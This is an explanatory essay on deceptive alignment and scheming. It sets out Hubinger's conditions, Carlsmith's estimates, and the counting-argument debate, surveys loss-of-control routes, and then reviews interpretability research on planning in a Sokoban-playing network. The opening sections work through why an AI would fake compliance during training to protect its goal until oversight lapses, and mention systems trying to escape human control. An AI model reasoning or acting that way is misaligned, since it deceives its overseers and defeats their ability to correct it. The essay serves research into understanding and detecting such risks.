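A two-period example shows when compliance is worthwhile. Suppose that during training the warehouse system could send out 10 units of parcels by flooding the bay with empty boxes. Staff would then retrain it, and it would score nothing in the later period. If it fills real orders instead, it sends out only 2 units now, but its goal has a chance p of surviving until oversight lapses, when it can send out 30. Compliance gives 2 + 30p on average, which beats 10 if p is above about 27%.

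| Situation | Pursue the goal at once | Comply first |
|---|---|---|
| Later parcels count, p = 50% | 10 | 17 |
| Later parcels count, p = 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Later parcels don't count | 10 | 2 |

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment, and the example assumes all three. First, the system's objective must extend across parameter updates. Otherwise, what training does to the system later has no bearing on its objective, and it pursues its goal at once, as in the bottom row. Second, the system must have some idea of the base objective and know that training selects for it. Without this knowledge, it can't connect the empty boxes to its later score, so it has no reason to give up 8 units now. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because the system can act to end the threat, since temporary compliance gains it nothing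 if the threat never ends.

A system could pick up the knowledge it needs without anyone intending it to. Hubinger and colleagues mention an agent that forecasts technology shares. Its developers might give it data on current AI, and it could work out its own situation from that data. The last condition depends only on what the system expects, so a system that wrongly believed nobody was watching could also be deceptive, though it would presumably be easier to catch.

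Hubinger and colleagues give an example with five rounds on a small grid, two in training and three afterwards. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B. If it goes to B at once, training changes its goal and it has visited B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can visit B in the three that follow. They add that deception might be worthwhile even for an agent that can't tell which round it is in. If it goes to B with 60% probability each round, it averages about 1.13 visits, slightly more than the one it gets by going there at once. But it also has an 84% chance of revealing its goal during training. In this example, concealing when training ends removes most of the benefit of deception. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could fully conceal this in practice, because people build these systems to tackle new problems and run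 them for longer than in training.

The value of p is also open to dispute. Once a system complies fully, its real goal no longer affects its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to leave that goal largely unchanged after that, which they call crystallisation. Carlsmith is less sure, because training continues to adjust the network towards better performance, and if the network's goals are not separate from its skills, the goals may change too. Compliance would then be a poor way to protect a goal. Even if the goal survived, the system might never gain enough power to make complying worthwhile.

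A single deceptive system wouldn't necessarily cause a loss of control either. Hubinger and colleagues relay a scenario by Paul Christiano in which systems that run large pieces of infrastructure start pursuing their own goals one at a time. The damage may be catastrophic, but people can probably still recover. As society hands more of its affairs to such systems, it becomes unable to recover if many of them fail at once. A simultaneous failure may be most likely during a war or a natural disaster. No single system has to be overwhelmingly capable for people to lose control in this way.

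### The dispute over counting goals

Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, if developers train it by ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He says he is "just pulling a number from my gut", and the estimate assumes much of what the six premises assert, since it applies only to models that already have goals and know they are in training.

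Carlsmith's basic reason is that many different goals would lead a system to scheme. If good performance is a useful step towards power, then a system that wants parcels, paperclips or almost anything else has a motive to perform well. A system that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. The strict form of the counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because most of the goals that earn high reward would lead a system to scheme. Carlsmith prefers a hazier form, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this is not especially principled.

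Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They discuss an experiment in which a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. For each remaining pair, it could output any of 19,999 possible sums and still fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of these sets of answers are nonsense outside the training data, yet the network learned to add. In other work they cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that such bad solutions do exist by deliberately training networks to fail on new data. Those networks scored almost perfectly on the training set but below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while an ordinarily trained network reached 98.5%.

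Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a line at random across a circle, from edge to edge. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is one third if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, one half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and one quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the choice is made, and nobody can yet specify this for the goals that training produces.

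Evan Hubinger objected in the discussion under the essay that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of behaviours, because training produces programs, and many programs can have the same behaviour. Suppose every program is 20 bits long, and the task is to fit some points that lie on a straight line. If describing the line takes 5 bits, the other 15 can hold anything, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs draw that line. If storing the points one by one takes 12 bits, only 2⁸, or 256, programs fit the points that way, whatever they output elsewhere. By this count, far more programs use general rules than memorise the points, and the absurd conclusion about addition no longer follows.

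Hubinger's reply keeps counting valid as a method, but it makes the case for scheming depend on which kind of network is simpler. One commenter argued that "any goal will do" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", since any available goal would do. Others answered that the argument now rested entirely on simplicity, and that nobody had shown that neural networks favour programs that are short in this sense. Carlsmith thinks schemers gain little from simpler goals, because any capable system has to understand honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's goals can be simpler only in how they refer to these concepts. He guesses that the extra reasoning involved in scheming outweighs this gain in simplicity.

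Belrose and Pope go further, arguing that what researchers know about training is evidence against scheming. This is partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less", 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, although the two don't measure quite the same thing because he assumes a coherent and aware system from the outset.

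They also doubt that a system's internal objective, if it has one, would govern what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose operation plans and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope expect that, however many plans it compares, it will find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever, rather than a scheme to blackmail the hospital. This is a good objection to quickly concluding that a system pursues a goal creatively because it searches. The objection is weaker for systems trained over long periods to achieve difficult results, because a system whose scoring rule could be fooled by odd plans would earn little reward. Critics also pointed out that people have internal goals and do scheme, so the argument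 can't rule out scheming for every kind of mind.

Counting therefore gives a reason to take scheming seriously when we know almost nothing about how training shapes goals, but this reason weakens as we learn more. *Counting arguments in AI safety* points out, for example, that hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time.

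### Goals that end with the task

The bottom row of the earlier table suggests that the simplest way to weaken the threat is for the system to give no weight to what happens after the current task. Such a system has nothing to gain from protecting its goal, and if the goal is wrong, the error tends to show at once. Carlsmith therefore treats goals that extend beyond the episode as a requirement for scheming. He uses "episode" to mean the period over which training actually pushes a system to get good results.

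Training discourages such goals at first. If the warehouse system neglects today's orders to prepare for next year, it loses reward, and gradient descent weakens whatever led it to do so. Developers can add to this pressure by offering the system chances to trade present reward for later gain, but they have to do this before it understands that it is in training. After that, a system with a far-reaching goal will pass up these chances, so it will lose no reward and gradient descent will not weaken the goal.

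Carlsmith thinks short episodes reduce the risk, but they don't guarantee short-term goals. A network may learn to value parcels with no time limit. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* compares this to people who build for posterity, even though nothing that happens after they die can reward or punish them. Developers can also misjudge how long an episode is. Carlsmith cites work by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which very simple agents learned to improve their results across episodes, even though the training method appeared to optimise each episode separately.

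Gradient descent might also turn a system with harmless short-term goals into a schemer because schemers score better. The change would have to happen through small improvements, which Carlsmith considers a serious obstacle, but he can't rule it out.

However, a company would like to tell a system to make as much money as possible over the next year, and training for that requires long episodes. Carlsmith thinks that much useful research on making AI safe could be done with short-term goals, so developers have some choice. A goal's scope is separate from its duration, so a system with one hour to win a contract might still try to read its rivals' email.

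### Loss of control without a mesa-optimiser

Many of the ways to lose control don't need a learned planner with the wrong goal. One is a badly chosen reward, a failure of outer alignment that could be just as harmful even if inner alignment succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word when its makers want accurate and helpful answers. If the warehouse system's internal objective matched its reward, more machines and staying switched on would still help it achieve that objective. Carlsmith warns that a system that cares only about reward within a long episode might fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, to get that reward.

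People can also supply the goal themselves, even if training has not produced a mesa-optimiser. A developer can write a search procedure by hand, or connect a language model to tools and tell it what to achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it possible that people will lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already act with considerable autonomy, and even earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own running. Someone who meant harm could give such an agent a destructive goal. The document also says that developers cannot effectively safeguard models whose weights anyone can download.

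Humans might also lose control without any AI system planning for it. The consensus cites Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Each company or ministry might have sensible reasons for handing over one more decision, and it could hand that decision to a system that uses simple heuristics as easily as to a planner. The result could meet Bengio's definition if taking the decisions back had become extremely expensive.

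These routes make learned planners less central to the overall risk than the 2019 argument might suggest, but the routes need different remedies. Better rewards address a badly chosen objective, and laws or access controls address reckless release. Neither helps much with a system that has learned a different goal and hides it. Carlsmith considers schemers the most worrying kind of misaligned system because they would try to defeat the tests meant to expose them. If researchers can't tell from behaviour what such a system is planning, they need evidence from inside the network.

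## How do researchers know that a Sokoban-playing network plans?

A network trained to play Sokoban can be a learned planner small enough to study closely. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that played the game as though it were planning, although it had no built-in planner. Two later teams looked inside networks of the same design and found plans that they could read and, to a large extent, change.

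### A game with irreversible moves

A Sokoban player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level can't be solved if that corner isn't a target.

Some mistakes are harder to see. For example, a corridor might have one target at its entrance, a box and a second target at its far end, and another box right beside the entrance. Pushing that box onto the nearest target earns a reward at once, but it also seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the box at the far end. The player has to push the nearer box out of the way first.

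The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gets 10 more when all four boxes are in place. It also loses a small amount at each step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give this as 0.1, while Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues give 0.01, so the base objective differed slightly between these studies. At 0.1 a step, an agent that solves a level in 30 moves without pushing any box off a target scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that seals the corridor, places three boxes and then wanders until the 120-move limit scores 3 − 12 = −9. Training in both later studies also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, but 10 points thirty moves away are still worth about 4 now, more than the 1 point for the nearest target.

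Guez and colleagues generated the levels at random, including 900,000 for training, so an agent couldn't do well on new levels by memorising old ones. They also made a medium set from levels that a weaker trained network had failed ten times, and a hard set from levels that a stronger one had failed to solve.

### A network with no built-in planner

Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it can keep or overwrite at each step. The convolutional version arranges this memory in a grid that matches the board. Each layer's main memory holds 32 numbers for every square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network also passes a summary of the whole board to every square, so information can travel quickly between distant squares.

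The version that both later teams studied has three such layers and runs the full set three times before each move, for nine rounds of computation in total. Researchers call each run of the full set a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next. A final part of the network turns the result into a choice of move and an estimate of future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues' copy has 1,285,125 parameters, which makes it tiny compared with a language model.

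This design makes the DRC a model-free agent. The design probably still makes planning easier to learn, because the grid-shaped memory suits a puzzle on a grid and the repeated ticks leave time to refine an answer.

A high score in Sokoban is poor evidence that a network plans. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen, while three networks designed around planning solved between 56% and 84%. But a large ResNet, an image-processing network with no memory, solved 96%.

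### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They looked for three behaviours that a planner ought to show. A planner should cope with new situations, and their agent, trained with four boxes, did only 3.5% worse with seven. It should learn from limited data, and an agent trained on 10,000 levels did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels. It should also do better when given more time to compute.

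To test this last property, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. These "thinking steps" improved results on medium levels by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues, whose own DRC solved 76.6% of medium levels unaided, report that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%. They don't say whether this is in percentage points, which would make the new rate 81.3%, or a relative gain, which would make it 80.2%. The gain is modest and shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. It comes largely from avoiding hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without it.

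The agent also seems to take extra time without anyone forcing it to. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a small loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage.

If the loops serve to gain time, thinking steps should be able to replace them. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The team also waited until the agent was about to begin a loop and made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps, the median length of a whole solution in the training levels. Finally, the team trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller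 penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent looping or standing still hardly changed.

None of this settles how the network picks its moves, because extra ticks also give information more time to spread across the board. A network could use that time to mark more and more squares where a box would get stuck, then react to the marks one move at a time. It would avoid more traps when it had more time, and it might wander until the marks settled, without representing any future actions. Bush and colleagues therefore tested whether the DRC contained plans or only heuristics that produced similar behaviour.

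### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues needed evidence that the agent formed plans, evaluated them and acted on them. They first guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on the squares next to it. They then tested for two concepts.

The first, agent approach direction, records the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. The second, box push direction, records which way the agent will next push a box off a square. Either can be up, down, left, right or "never". Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up onto a target. The box's first two squares get the label "right", the third gets "up", and the target gets "never". Following the labels from square to square gives the box's whole route. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could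 fill them in only after the level had ended.

They then trained probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest probe takes the 32 numbers for a single square in a single layer and multiplies them by one set of weights for each of the five labels, which makes 160 parameters. It doesn't use the numbers for neighbouring squares, so it can't compute a route itself.

Most squares in a level have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting that label. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each label separately with an F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and rarely gives the label to other squares. The five scores for box pushes in the second layer average 0.93 out of 1, and those for the agent's own movements average 0.86. The same kind of probe gets only 0.25 and 0.23 when given the raw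 board.

That baseline is weak because one square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go. Probes that see a three-by-three patch give a fairer comparison. On box pushes, the raw-board probe then improves to 0.52, but the network probe improves only slightly, to 0.95. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information at the single square.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a numbered list of moves. They gave the probes looking for this list a whole layer of the network's memory and 64 times as many parameters, but these did only a little better than probes that read the raw board. This suggests that any plan the network has is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of instructions.

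### Watching the plan improve

If the arrows came from planning, they should get better as the network runs for longer. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels and read its arrows after each of the 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted the agent's later actions steadily better. In individual levels, the team could see the agent replace an obvious route that wouldn't work with a longer one that did.

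They also built levels with the corridor trap described earlier, varying the corridor's length. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. Planning step by step along a route should produce this pattern, but so should any other process that spreads from square to square. The arrows help to distinguish these explanations. In the examples shown, the agent at first planned to seal the corridor, and changed this plan only once its planned path reached back to the entrance. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism that builds such paths.

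Of the three requirements for planning, evaluation has the least direct support here. Much of the evidence for it is examples of the network dropping a bad plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores several plans and chooses the best, but found none.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the arrows by altering them to try to steer the agent. Each probe has a pattern of 32 weights for each label, and the researchers added these patterns to the network's memory at chosen squares.

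The researchers designed two sets of levels, one with a short and a long route for the agent and the other with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, they added the pattern for "never" to squares along that route. They also added the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and the researchers ran each test with five separately trained probes. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

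| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe pattern | Agent's path: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between patterns. With only two routes available, anything that steers the agent away from the short one may be enough to send it down the long one. The first-layer result for boxes, 56.2% against 31.5%, is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself. The third-layer result is much stronger evidence, because random patterns hardly ever produced the long box route and the probe's patterns usually did.

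Another experiment provides better evidence because its changes improved the agent's play. Clumsy interference can easily make a network play worse, but it's unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor-trap levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. In some runs they added a single arrow, showing the agent stepping into the corridor entrance. The arrow carried no direct information about the box that the agent was about to push there. With suitable settings, the agent pushed the box aside and solved levels that it otherwise failed.

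To track the arrows through training, the team also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps than without. Copies whose arrows were easier to read tended to gain more from the extra time. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to improve its plan, but it's weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

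### A second team and harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for about two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues' agent. They adapted the other team's probes, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies, so their study is only a partly independent check. But they used the hard set of levels, which are much harder than the simple, purpose-made levels in which Bush and colleagues had steered their agent.

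A probe for box directions that combined all three layers reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The predicted routes grew longer and more accurate as the agent took more thinking steps.

Researchers also used the probe to examine the network's plan during the pacing loops. At the start of a loop, the plan was unusually poor, with an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because a poor plan has more room to improve. The experiments that replaced loops with standing still are better evidence that the agent benefits from the extra time.

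Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the loops deliberate. But a probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 score of only 31%, and they concluded that the network probably doesn't represent whether it is in one. Perhaps the agent doesn't decide to stop and think, and just wanders until its plan is complete enough to favour a particular push.

### Two ways to alter an arrow

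The two teams changed the network's memory in different ways. Bush and colleagues added the same pattern whatever the memory already contained. That can be too little if the network strongly favours another direction. Taufeeque and colleagues instead calculated the smallest change that would bring the probe's reading up to a chosen level:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the memory at a square, p is the probe's pattern for the desired direction, h·p is the current reading, α is the chosen level, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in p. Suppose ‖p‖² is 2, the current reading is 4 and α is 30. Adding p once raises the reading only to 6. The formula adds p thirteen times, which raises the reading to 30. If the reading is already above 30, the formula adds nothing. The team also set the readings for the other four labels to zero. The team says it needed this method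 to see any effect on the hard levels.

They also counted success differently, checking at individual steps whether the agent moved as the altered arrow indicated, rather than whether it solved a whole level by a chosen route. For boxes it did so 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures came when the new direction would have left the box stuck, so they also calculated a best-case figure. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, which raised the rate to 82.5%. The increase partly reflects the extra attempts, since three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

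Changing the agent's own arrows worked only 7.1% of the time on average, and 20.7% at best, whereas Bush and colleagues had found the agent's path easier to change than the box's. The choice of levels may explain the difference. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had just two ways to reach the boxes. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, they too could make the agent take either one. Where many paths were possible, the box arrows had more influence than the agent's. Both teams suspect that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and fits the agent's path to that plan.

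After an intervention stopped, the agent often dropped the worse route the researchers had imposed and worked out a better one. This lowers the interventions' success rate, but a planner that keeps updating its plan could be expected to switch routes in this way.

Another test separated the memory grid from the rest of the network. The final part of a DRC accepts only boards of one size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the grid. Without further training, the altered network solved only 64 (13%) of 484 levels that were taller and wider than the training boards, but some of those levels had three to four times the area. On a series of zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on everything larger, however much time it had to compute.

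### Other networks and another game

There is less evidence for other kinds of network. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which has no memory and computes everything again at each move. The box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%, nearly as high as for the DRC, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The predictions improved through the early and middle layers, so the network may build its plan layer by layer instead of tick by tick. But no interventions tested whether what the probes detect in this network affects its moves.

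Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They describe the Mini PacMan probing results as preliminary. Sokoban is unusually convenient for this research because a few arrows on a fixed grid can show nearly everything that matters about a solution. Bush and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

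### What happened when AI agents investigated the network

In October 2026, Du and Chung reported in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that they had given the same research question to a group of AI agents. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Each run began with six agents, based on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They received the game, a trained network and the question of whether such networks form internal plans, but not the 2025 findings, and they had no internet access.

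Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts. Over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average, or 75.8%. They did best at reading concepts from the network and less well at using those concepts to change its behaviour. They missed the finding that the network plans from both ends of the problem. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%.

This gives only modest support to the original findings. Stephen Chung was an author of both studies. The language models could have seen the 2025 paper during training, and cutting off internet access wouldn't rule that out. An AI model scored the reports, although human experts who checked its scores without knowing which system had written each report mostly agreed with them.

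Du and Chung found that the other two systems failed because early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for, which spoiled their later work on plans and interventions. If Bush and colleagues had made the same mistake and tested only for a numbered list of moves, they would have found very little and might have concluded that the network didn't plan.

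## How does the Sokoban network build a plan and choose between plans?

Probes can read a plan from the Sokoban network, but they don't show how the network produces it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the DRC they had already probed (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that the network draws pieces of a route outwards from the boxes and the targets, joins them, erases pieces that run into walls, and suppresses all but one of the competing directions. They call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained.

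### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square on the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, which makes a map with one value per square. The network has 96 channels in total. In a path channel, the value at a square shows which way a box or the agent will move from there. For example, if a square is active in a box-right channel, the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

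A path channel is a single number that the network computes itself, so its source is much easier to trace than that of the earlier probes' outputs, which combined all 32 numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Which way a box will go from each square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Which way the agent will go from each square |
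| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions together |
| Next move, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The next move, copied across the board |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the positions of targets, and of some boxes and the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The top three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the rest make up the other 37. Many channels store a square's value one or two squares away from that square, so the team had to align the maps with the board first.

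To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's values with a simple formula. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real values when the formula used both the objects on the board and the later moves, but only 0.21 when it used the objects alone. The box channels evidently contain information about future moves that isn't simply copied from the picture.

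The network has short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Together they can represent two boxes that will cross the same square at different times in different directions, which a single arrow on the square can't. Suppose the agent will push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down from it. The long-term "down" channel is active at that square well in advance, while the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel switched off. Once the first box has passed, the "right" activation fades and the "down" activation moves into the short-term channel.

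### Drawing a route from both ends

The rest of the process is easiest to follow in a small hypothetical level, similar to one the team built with two equally good routes. A square block of wall has floor all round it. A box stands just off the block's top left corner, and the target is just off the bottom right corner, five squares to the right of the box and five down. The agent can push the box along the top of the block and then down its right side, or down the left side and then along the bottom. Both routes take ten pushes. Where each route turns, the outer wall stops the box from going straight on.

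The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. The kernels in its memory layers are three by three, so each computes a value from a square and its eight neighbours.

The network's encoder, which reads the picture of the board, starts the plan. In the box-right channels, it activates squares at and just to the right of the box. It also activates squares just to the left of the target, because a box pushed right onto the target has to come from there. In the box-down channels, it activates squares at and just below the box, and just above the target. The plan now consists of four short segments, and the box's square has similar values for "right" and "down".

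Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. One kernel copies each value in a box-right channel to the next square on the right, where the push would take the box. Another copies it to the square on the left, since a push from there would bring the box to the current square. The segment that started at the box grows forwards along the top of the block, while the segment above the target grows backwards up the right side. At the top right corner, a turn kernel passes activation between the box-right and box-down channels, which joins the two segments into one route. The other route forms in the same way round the bottom left corner. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so a segment mostly turns where it can't continue straight.

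Bush and colleagues had already seen routes growing from both ends in their probe's output, and the kernels explain how this happens. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a rule for where each action leads. The agent is model-free, so training must have produced this rule. The rule is quite narrow, however, because the network considers each box separately, whereas a classical search program would represent the entire board after each push.

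A kernel of this size can move a value only one square at a time. The network moves values faster by having several channels for the same direction in different layers, so a segment can advance in each layer in turn. On one 20-by-20 level, segments extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps.

### Obstacles and pruning

The encoder and the channels that hold the positions of fixed objects add negative values at target and wall squares. These values cancel the incoming activation, which stops the extension kernels from continuing a route past the target or through a wall.

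The extension kernels that draw a route also copy negative values, which in effect lets the network backtrack from a dead end. Suppose an extra wall square blocks the top route halfway along. The segment growing right from the box stops when it reaches the wall. The kernel that copies "right" values leftwards then copies the wall's negative value onto the last square of the segment, then onto the one before it, and so on back to the box. This weakens "right" at the box's square and leaves "down" as the stronger direction.

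The team followed a real case on the 20-by-20 level. A segment growing backwards from the target reached a fork, where it could continue upwards or turn left. It continued upwards, turned when it met a wall, and then met another wall. A negative value spread back from there towards the fork, the other branch became active, and this branch connected with the segment from the box. When the team forced the values around the final wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went through the wall.

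The researchers then tried the same change on examples from 512 levels. In each example, a planned square had lost more than half its activation in a single step, after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of the examples from long-term channels, but in only 48.9% of those from short-term channels. They note that negative values have other functions in short-term channels, including the competition between directions. The result for long-term channels is good evidence that negative values cause planned squares to lose activation. But the researchers selected examples that looked like pruning, so the percentages don't measure how often the network prunes or how often pruning helps it solve a level.

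### Competition between directions

Without the extra wall square, both routes reach the target, and "right" and "down" again have almost equal values at the box's square. The network chooses between them with a winner-takes-all mechanism. At every square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a direction with a slightly higher value increases its lead until the others have faded. Long-term channels aren't part of this mechanism, so the network can keep a plan for later alongside the current one.

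A made-up rule shows how quickly a network can choose between two directions. Each round doubles each direction's value, subtracts the other direction's value, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The lead triples each round, so even a tiny difference soon determines the winner. In the real network, the box-down channel also reinforces itself slightly more than the box-right channel, which breaks ties. On the team's level with two equally good routes, "down" won at the box's square by the end of the second step, and the route that began with "right" disappeared.

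The researchers tested this by setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. With the invented rule, both values likewise climb to 1 if neither is subtracted from the other.

The numbers in the path channels therefore mark out a route and also determine whether the network keeps it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, the part of a search program that scores the options. The comparison is loose. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function". It is harder to tell whether these values amount to an objective than to explain how the network uses them to pick a route.

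Once the network has a route for the box, the agent-movement channels copy it, shifted by a square because the agent has to stand behind the box. They also use their own extension kernels to find the agent's way to the box. Four channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the board, where the final part of the network reads it. After each move, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes and cancels the arrow the agent has just followed.

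### Why shorter routes usually win

Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. If both ends of a route advance one square per round, a route of 7 squares connects after 4 rounds and a route of 13 squares after 7. By the time the longer route could connect, the winner-takes-all mechanism is already suppressing it. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length, even though training took 0.1 off the reward for every step.

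The team checked this on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They put both routes into the network's memory with two squares missing from each and let the network fill in the rest. Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the longer one, which had reached it along a straight line, where the extension kernels pass on more activation. When the researchers instead left out three squares from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. Neither route's length had changed, so length can't explain the different result. This is only one level, and the network would be unlikely to get into such a state on its own. But in normal play the shorter route is nearly always completed first as well, which makes it hard to tell whether the network chooses it for its length or because it was completed first.

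So the network mostly takes short routes, as the step penalty encourages, without scoring them by length. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels, so it may still keep track of length somewhere. They regard the mismatch between the training reward and the values that select a route as benign.

### Testing the channels

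If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should make the network play much worse. To test this, the researchers replaced the values in a group of channels at every step with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels then held only what the network could work out in a single step.

| Channels altered | Number | Drop in solve rate |
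|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

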